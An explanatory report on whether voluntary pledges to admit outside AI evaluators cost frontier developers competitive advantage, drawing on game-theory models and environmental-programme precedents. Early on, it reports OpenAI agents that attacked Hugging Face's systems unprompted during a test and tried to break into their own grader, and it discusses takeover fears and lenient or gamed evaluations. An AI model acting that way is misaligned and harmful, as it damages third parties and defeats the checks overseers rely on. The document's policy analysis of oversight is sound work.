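# Whether voluntary pledges of outside testing cost AI developers their competitive advantage, and how investors respond

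## What developers have pledged and what they could lose

A testing pledge is a voluntary promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to let outsiders test its models or inspect its safety practices. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's company xAI. These companies replace their best models every few months. A pledge that delays a release by a few weeks or reveals a training method could therefore reduce a developer's competitive advantage, meaning whatever lets it earn more than its rivals, such as a technical lead, trade secrets, customers' trust, cheaper capital or better staff. A pledge could also add to that advantage if customers prefer models that outsiders have examined.

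An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that does the testing or reviewing. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in California, or companies. For most of the short history of these pledges, evaluators did pre-deployment testing, examining a model before its public release. They might check whether it helps someone plan a cyberattack or deceives its users. Much of the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws.

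Embedded evaluation goes much further, because outsiders work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, they watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to staff directly. Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer behaved. A tester can discover that the model writes working attack code, but not that the company skipped a check it claims to run, or that an engineer patched over something odd that appeared halfway through training.

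Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking. A big bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners have government authority, whereas an AI developer's evaluators are there by invitation.

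### From the 2023 commitments to the September essay

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have their systems tested for security before release, partly by independent experts. It did not specify who the experts would be, how long they would have, or what a company should do if they found something alarming. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it has since dropped that promise.

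The pledge that set off the present argument came on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thought could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents, during a test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

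His remedy had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who make such agreements can break competition law, so this step would need help from governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the request as an antitrust waiver. The third step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China. The newspaper describes four ascending levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

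On 12 September, Anthropic committed to the first step, outside scrutiny, immediately and regardless of what its rivals did. It asked governments to require other developers to do the same. The second and third steps depended on other parties, and Anthropic made no specific commitments under either, so it did not commit to any particular pace of development.

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development. The New Indian Express column points out that, from outside, a data centre training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A developer that agreed to slow down would want to know that its rivals had slowed too, and only someone inside those companies could tell it. The column expresses doubt that even this would be enough, because limiting the rate of self-improvement requires a way to measure it,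 and nobody has built one yet.

### What the other developers promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X the same day. He agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea, and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight in the hands of a few entities, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

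Altman's was the only one of these replies to include a commitment that anyone could later check. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's plan as a whole.

A wider and shallower promise followed on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft is not among the signatories whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs* lists. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

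- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders and sees to it that the company fixes whatever they find.

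The Accord is not a law, though its signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

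The Accord turned Google, Meta and xAI's general goodwill towards evaluators into a testing pledge, but a weaker one than Anthropic and OpenAI had made two weeks earlier. The audit clause does not call for employee-like access, and an auditor can assess whether a company's controls operate as intended by reading documents and interviewing a few managers. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model. Trump had already refused to support a slowdown, so it is unsurprising that he could sign an accord without such a limit.

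Anthropic and OpenAI then acted differently on their two stronger promises. Anthropic let METR's staff in during October, on terms fairly close to what Amodei had described. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as a first phase of embedded assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and thought the four organisations were well chosen, but he also thought the programme plainly fell short of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating to the easier of its two commitments. Other safety researchers told NPR much the same for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers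 worry it won't be enough* (2026). The retreat may prove temporary, since these are pilots; Transluce's lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Still, Altman's wording in September had committed OpenAI to more than a pilot.

### Promises to be tested and promises to slow down

Anthropic's support for slowing down was mostly advocacy until November 30, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and announced several measures that Anthropic would take by itself. The company postponed the start of its next model's pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text) from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay is six weeks or more and that Anthropic will wait longer if it judges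 in January that its security and safety work is still inadequate. Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of his harsher critics, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly lost for words.

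These are slowdown pledges, voluntary promises to delay, pause or slow the development of more capable models. A testing pledge takes staff time and risks exposing secrets or embarrassing the developer, but the developer can admit evaluators to every meeting and still train as fast as before. A developer that delays pre-training by six weeks loses that time whether or not outsiders are involved. Anthropic delayed because it wanted time to protect its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend), not because an evaluator ordered it to.

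How much a developer loses by slowing down also depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Amodei argued in September that a *coordinated* strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible within a group, because if every member loses six weeks, none falls behind another. The argument does not apply to a company that slows down alone, and Amodei does not claim that it does. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The effect of testing depends less on what rivals do, although a developer that shows its methods to outsiders while its competitors show nothing risks leaking those methods.

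The September essay made a testing pledge that took effect at once and called for the whole industry to slow. Share prices fell after the essay, but investors could have been responding to either part, so the fall does not establish that admitting evaluators caused it.

### Four ways a testing pledge could change a developer's position

The most obvious disadvantage is a delayed release. Suppose an evaluator needs three weeks with a finished model and the developer waits for the report. A rival with an equally good model can launch in those three weeks and sign up the customers who wanted the newest model. Most of this loss comes from the waiting rather than the testing itself. Evaluators who work alongside the staff during training could have most of their answers by the time the model is ready, in which case the developer need not delay the release.

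Outside testing can also leak secrets. An evaluator who learns a model's architecture, the design of its network, might be working for a competitor a month later. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from METR's staff by default for this reason. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. But the information a company most wants to hide can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Mowshowitz, discussing the November essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise of employee-like access failed because of this conflict, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

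An adverse finding can also constrain a developer. If evaluators reported, a week before launch, that a new model breaks into computers it was never asked to touch, the pledges would give them no power to stop the release. But the company would have the finding in writing, and under the Accord a committee of its directors would have to make sure it was dealt with. Launching anyway would be hard to explain to customers, and harder to explain in court if the model then did damage. It is less clear how much the developer would lose. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who does not favor slowing down, told an audience in September that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it. A developer that follows his advice would hold the model back no matter who found the flaw, and finding it before launch is cheaper than finding it afterwards. The developer loses most if it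 would have released the model despite knowing about the problem, or if the evaluator is wrong.

The fourth effect, a gain in trust, benefits the developer. A hospital choosing between two models of similar quality might take the one that outsiders have examined. The Accord's signatories evidently hoped for this, since they wrote of developing technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they told this to the companies they had turned down, those companies took an interest in the practice too. He offers no figures, and Mowshowitz points out that such evidence has a weakness, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite whatever Anthropic is proud of.

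How much trust a pledge can earn depends on who does the evaluating. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", with no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on the findings. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, though it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A developer can protect itself against leaks and awkward findings by choosing a friendly evaluator, withholding access to sensitive systems and keeping some control over what gets published, but each precaution gives a sceptical customer less reason to believe the report.

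## What economic theory predicts

To a profit-seeking developer, a testing pledge is worth making if it brings in more than it costs. As a sum:

Net value = T + A − D − L − B

Each term is a change in the developer's expected profit, in today's money, compared with making no pledge.

- T (trust) is the extra profit from customers who buy more because outsiders have examined the model, and from cheaper insurance, capital and recruitment.
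- A (avoided accidents) is the fall in the probability of a harmful accident, multiplied by what that accident would cost the developer in lawsuits, fines and lost customers.
- D (delay) is the profit lost while a finished model waits for its testers, plus anything the developer later loses to rivals who launched in the meantime.
- L (leaks) is the probability that a secret escapes through the evaluator, multiplied by what the secret is worth.
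- B (blocked releases) is the probability that testers find something that stops a release the developer would otherwise have made, multiplied by the profit forgone.

Fees and staff time cost something too, but not much for a company of this size.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that audits win over hesitant companies and government agencies, help a product stand out in competitive procurement, and produce evidence that a developer can use in court. Insurers could also offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. These are reasonable expectations rather than measured effects.

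A developer may also keep only part of T, as a model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests. In the model, a provider rents its AI to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such accidents, so safer AI is worth more to them. But the provider pays for all of its safety work and, because it bargains with each agency over the fee, collects only a share of what that work saves. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the whole industry's profits, even though the agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and treats safety investment as extra training data, though the same bargaining would apply to outside testing.

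A is smaller than the full harm of an accident because it includes only what the developer loses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a safety failure can injure people who never bought the product, as faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian. If those people cannot make the developer pay, their injuries do not count in A. So a pledge can benefit the public and still lose the developer money.

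How much a developer could lose through outside testing depends on how much the evaluator sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure, and warns that comprehensive disclosure could expose valuable intellectual property and details that attackers could exploit. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents auditing as a compromise between secrecy and publication, since an auditor can examine information withheld from the public. Auditing makes a leak less likely but still possible.

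B can overlap with A. If the blocked model would have caused an expensive disaster, the saving appears under A.

### A two-week delay in dollars

A developer with quarterly revenue of about $17 billion and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly the scale of the largest private developers in late 2026, takes in about $1.3 billion a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a new model adds 10% to revenue and that testing delays it by two weeks. The developer then defers 10% of $1.3 billion for each of two weeks, or about $260 million in revenue, which is less than 0.02% of its valuation.

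Even that is probably too high, because revenue is not profit and running the new model costs money. If the model sells for the same number of months whenever it launches, a delay only postpones the revenue, and the developer loses just the interest on it. The developer loses the full $0.26 billion if something unrelated to the launch date, such as a rival's next release, determines when the model becomes outdated.

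Repeated delays add up to a small share of the valuation. A developer that ships four such models a year and holds each back for two weeks gives up about $1 billion annually. If this continued forever and investors discounted future money at 10% a year, the present value of the losses would be about $10 billion, or 0.7% of the valuation.

Losing customers permanently matters far more than deferring revenue. Suppose a rival launches during those two weeks and permanently takes 1% of the developer's customers. If the valuation falls in proportion, the loss is $15 billion, nearly sixty times the deferred revenue. Permanently losing even one customer in 5,000 would cost more than the delay itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that delaying a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

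Customers might not stay away. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of being first, such as getting scarce talent and hardware early and making it hard for customers to switch. But they also cite research finding that latecomers often do better, because they learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. They present their analysis as a pessimistic case that assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first.

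The gains depend just as much on the assumptions. If outside testing permanently won the developer one extra customer for every thousand it has, that would be worth $1.5 billion, enough to pay for five two-week delays. If testing cut the chance of a $30 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $0.3 billion, enough to pay for one such delay.

A developer with large fixed costs has less room to delay a launch. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, and the payments are due whether or not a model has launched.

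### Racing against rivals

The analysis so far assumes that rivals do not change their behavior. In a race they do, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far their responses could go.

In one model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

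Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now wins with a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at

s = μ/(en)

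or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2 and face 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose complete safety.

Outside testing could make this race safer or more dangerous. If customers or courts punish carelessness, developers gain less by cutting corners. But rivals also learn from test results how capable each other's AI systems are. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster in this model rises from 50% to 67% when everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay in front.

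Openness makes restraint easier to sustain in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leading firm pauses purely out of self-interest until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

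The two models' predictions differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate. Real AI developers release new systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic. In their model, embedded evaluators also have a role because they can report on capabilities that a company has not yet released, which testers of finished systems cannot do.

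*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of slowing research, which is different from testing. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Each wants to be first, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. In the baseline, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, cuts that risk to 6%. If only one lab slows to the rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is a little over a quarter of the one under the common rule.

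Gan applies the model to September's White House Accord, whose audits can raise safety effort but leave every lab free to choose its speed. Raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% at every lab cuts the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by moving 75% of their computing power into capability research.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition to make the labs race at an assumed speed. The labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers, so the model has no T and cannot show whether an audited lab would win business.

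Gan's model can give a rough price for a slowdown pledge. With Gan's settings, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the main commercial prize by about 1.08. If three labs are level and one then falls six weeks behind, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement, its chance of the prize drops from 33% to 31%. The prize makes up half of the value at stake, so the lab loses about 3% of its expected value. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $50 billion, nearly 200 times the revenue deferred by a two-week test. Gan does not run this case, and the estimate leaves out the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

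The leaks (L) that a single developer fears would weaken the race if they happened across the industry. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses similar reasoning to propose that companies be required to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A company that sneaked capability research into that share would bear the whole cost, while its competitors would get the benefit. Gan cautions that, in practice, publication comes late, leaves out private work and reaches foreign rivals.

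### When a pledge pays without a match

Askell and colleagues reduce the choice between two companies to a comparison of expected payoffs. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is rational if

p × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only this company does)

is greater than

p × (payoff if only the rival cooperates) + (1 − p) × (payoff if neither does).

Whether a testing pledge weakens a developer's competitive position depends on how customers behave. The table shows one developer's payoff, in billions of dollars, in three imagined markets. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

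| Market | Both pledge | Only this developer pledges | Only the rival pledges | Neither pledges | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers reward testing | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | Pledging, whatever the rival does |
| Buyers are split | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Pledging if the rival probably will too |
| Buyers want the newest model | +1 | −2 | +2 | 0 | Not pledging, although both would gain if both did |

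If buyers reward outside testing, a developer gains most by pledging alone, because its rival then doesn't offer it. It still gains when both pledge and loses customers if only the rival does, so it has reason to pledge without any agreement.

When some buyers are impatient and others are cautious, a developer that pledges alone loses money because impatient customers leave while they wait for testing to finish. A developer that lets its rival pledge alone gains those customers but loses the cautious ones, and breaks even. The expected gain from pledging is p − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival also pledges, so a developer expects to profit from pledging only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow.

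If buyers just want the newest model, each developer does better by staying out of a testing pledge, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone will not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking it. Solving it requires customers, courts or a government to change the payoffs.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation regardless of its rivals, as a developer would if it expected buyers to reward testing. Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day, which also fits a market where buyers are split. Neither decision is strong evidence about the payoffs, since Anthropic may have been willing to lose money for its mission.

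Some research on AI races assumes that unsafe development gives a company an advantage. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game by Domingos and Han in which unsafe development earns a company 2.4 or 2.0 points a round and safe development earns 1.0 or 0.6, depending on what the rival does. The only deterrent is a risk that builds up over the race, and the game doesn't include customers who prefer safe products. A related laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), links unsafe choices to falling behind in the race. Its main findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game, so they are weak evidence about companies. If they do apply to companies, developers that are behind would be the most likely to break a testing pledge.

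Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if they do, a small loss if they do not, little to gain by cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Of these, a developer has most control over how much it loses if it goes first and others do not follow. *Who Can Say No?* suggests limiting that loss by disclosing how a company governs itself rather than what its models can do. This protects secrets but withholds the information on capabilities that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis need to keep each other in check.

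### Coordinated pausing

A testing pledge does not commit anyone to act on the results. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that ties test results to action. Developers have their most advanced models evaluated for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models when they hear of the failure. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

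The pause covers further training and release of the failed model and others like it. Developers also restrict access to similar models that are already on sale and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett want this drastic response only for rare and serious failures. They do not specify where the threshold should lie or how similar two models must be.

"Coordinated Pausing" (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to get AI developers to pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor, whose contracts would let it notify every client when one client's model fails. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

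Coordination makes B in the formula smaller for the developer whose model fails, because its rivals cannot sell to its customers while it repairs the fault. It also gives that developer less reason to hide the failure. But every participant now risks being stopped when another developer's model fails, so a developer that thinks it is more careful than the others has a reason to stay out.

Competition law is the main practical obstacle, since companies that agree to withhold products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor could avoid some of this difficulty. Gan notes that US guidance allows courts to weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case, and distinguishes agreements on safety from agreements on prices or output. A pause is hard to classify because it is a safety measure that also restricts what companies sell.

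Rivals outside the scheme limit how long a pause can last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped.

### What customers can infer from a pledge

The size of T depends on what customers infer from a pledge. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an expensive act can be persuasive. In his model, employers cannot observe ability, but able people find education easier. If the higher wage for graduates makes studying worthwhile only for able people, employers can identify them by their degrees, even if they learned nothing useful.

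Suppose customers' trust is worth $2 billion to an AI developer. Inviting outside evaluators costs a careful developer $1 billion and a careless one $4 billion, because evaluators are more likely to find something at the careless company that embarrasses it or blocks a release. Only the careful developer pledges, and customers are right to trust it. If both companies then get a redaction right, the power to remove specified information from the evaluator's report, and this cuts the careless developer's cost to $1.5 billion, both will pledge. Customers can then no longer tell them apart, and the careful developer loses most of the reward for being careful.

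By this standard, a delay is a poor signal of care, because waiting two weeks sets a careful developer back about as much as a careless one. The Accord has a similar weakness, because six quite different companies signed the same text.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as bad news. Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, which developers can prove but not fake. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each model scores 50, the average, so every developer above 50 publishes. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the very worst stay silent.

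If testing is expensive, the process stops before every developer is tested. Suppose a test costs the equivalent of 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 nets 10 if it pays for the test. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because it is then valued at the average of the silent developers, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Developers scoring below 20 therefore stay silent.

Certification errors also make a seller's silence less informative. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) studies two sellers whose certifier is sometimes wrong. A good seller that wrongly receives a bad result keeps quiet about it, so buyers cannot be sure that a quiet seller is bad.

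Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certifier may reveal little even when everyone uses it. Suppose the only certifier charges 50 points and announces only which developers came to be tested. Buyers pay 50 for a model from any developer who came, because they expect average quality, and nothing for one from a developer who stayed away, because they assume the worst. Even the worst developer loses nothing by paying the fee, so all of them pay it. The certifier ends up with all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about which models are better. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

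*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) assumes in its model that certification of this kind sorts companies without improving their products. If AI testing only sorted companies, any trust one developer gained would be lost by its rivals, and testing every developer would leave the industry poorer by the fees. But an evaluator may find a fault that the developer then repairs. That benefit belongs under A, and it remains when every company is tested.

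### When the developer chooses the evaluator

The argument about silence assumes that buyers know why a seller has left something out. When a developer redacts a paragraph, customers can't tell whether it described a failed test or a training method that the developer has good reason to keep secret. If they treat every redaction as a failure, they will punish developers for protecting legitimate secrets, but a developer can easily fool customers who assume that it is only protecting secrets.

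Lizzeri's certifier also commits to a disclosure rule that everyone can see. Competition among certifiers helps because buyers can reward a seller for choosing a strict one. If the contract between a developer and its evaluator is confidential, buyers can't tell a lenient evaluator from a strict one, and the developer can safely hire the lenient one. The evaluator has little leverage because it needs the developer's permission for access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that assessments are more trustworthy when the evaluator has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

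A developer can also test many times and publish the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues' finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and only luck separated their scores, the best would typically score about two standard deviations too high. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also simulates evaluators that depend for revenue on the companies they evaluate, but its runs with language models cover only two random seeds, too few to show how much this dependence matters.

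The evaluator's effort also matters. In the model in *Audit the Auditors* (2026), auditors try harder when others are more likely to discover what they missed and penalise them for it. The voluntary pledges don't name anyone to recheck an AI evaluator's work, so the main penalty an evaluator faces for missing a problem is damage to its reputation.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press their assessors to call their models safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It suggests averaging the estimates of several assessors, with the same weights for every company. No developer could then gain by choosing the most lenient assessor, though developers could still lobby the whole panel.

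### When a pledge becomes a rule

Anthropic wants governments to require embedded evaluation of its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite some critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) shows how that can happen. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The rivals then produce less, prices rise, and the company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

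If meeting an evaluation rule cost $50 million a year regardless of the developer's size, the expense would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, but 10% for a start-up with $500 million. In Tsoy's model, too, an overly strict safety minimum can drive a provider out of the market. Tsoy also cites work by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2025) in which a new provider can enter the market only if its model is sufficiently safe compared with the others.

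A rule that applied to every large developer should not put any of the largest companies at much of a disadvantage to the others. A two-week wait would cost each of them a similar share of revenue, and if all of them waited, none could take customers from the others in the meantime. The rule could also exempt small companies, but a company that had just grown past the exemption would be at a disadvantage because it would pay the same fixed cost as the largest companies out of much less revenue. Fees in proportion to revenue, paid into a common fund, would remove most of that disadvantage and would also stop developers from paying their evaluators directly.

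The critics' suspicion is harder to dismiss because, in racing theory, having fewer competitors can make the race safer. In Gan's baseline, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them and 50% when there are three. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. An incumbent that wanted to shut out a newcomer could therefore sincerely argue that doing so would improve safety, and customers would pay for the added safety through higher prices.

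## What happened to firms in other industries that volunteered for outside scrutiny

Too few companies train frontier AI models for anyone to compare those that allowed outside testing with similar ones that did not. Chemical makers and other large polluters are easier to study because, from the late 1980s, hundreds of American firms joined voluntary environmental programmes while many of their competitors did not. Federal law also required factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined a programme, so researchers could check what the volunteers did after joining.

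Some programmes involved cutting pollution, which resembles a slowdown pledge because the firm has to change how it makes its products. Others involved adopting good management practices or having an auditor certify them, which is closer to a testing pledge.

### Toxic releases and profits

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme's name, 33/50, came from its targets of a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995 (*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, Resources). Companies that joined got public recognition but no relief from inspections. Innes and Sam (2008) report that the EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral".

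Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical firms that joined the program with those that stayed out, correcting for differences between firms that choose to join and those that don't. Joining led firms to cut their toxic releases. It also lowered their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, which Khanna and Damon inferred from each firm's stock market valuation.

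This pattern makes sense if the costs of a pledge come early and the benefits come late. A firm pays for new equipment at once, but it can take years for the investment to attract customers or prevent a lawsuit. Khanna and Damon found that firms had a strong incentive to join because they could gain public recognition and avoid both liabilities and the cost of complying with future regulations. The long-run gain is a forecast by investors, though, not money the firms had earned. Part of it also depends on whether the government eventually regulates, because preparing early for a rule gives a firm no advantage over its rivals if the rule never comes.

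Later work supports the effect on pollution but suggests it was smaller. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, but that the difference shrank when the analysis used participation data for whole firms.

### How shareholders reacted to environmental pledges

*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) studied two other American programmes. Climate Leaders, run by the EPA, required a company to measure its greenhouse gas emissions, set a target for cutting them over five to ten years, typically by about 15%, and report its progress annually. Ceres, a network of environmental groups, asked companies to endorse ten general principles and publish a yearly report, but did not require them to set a target.

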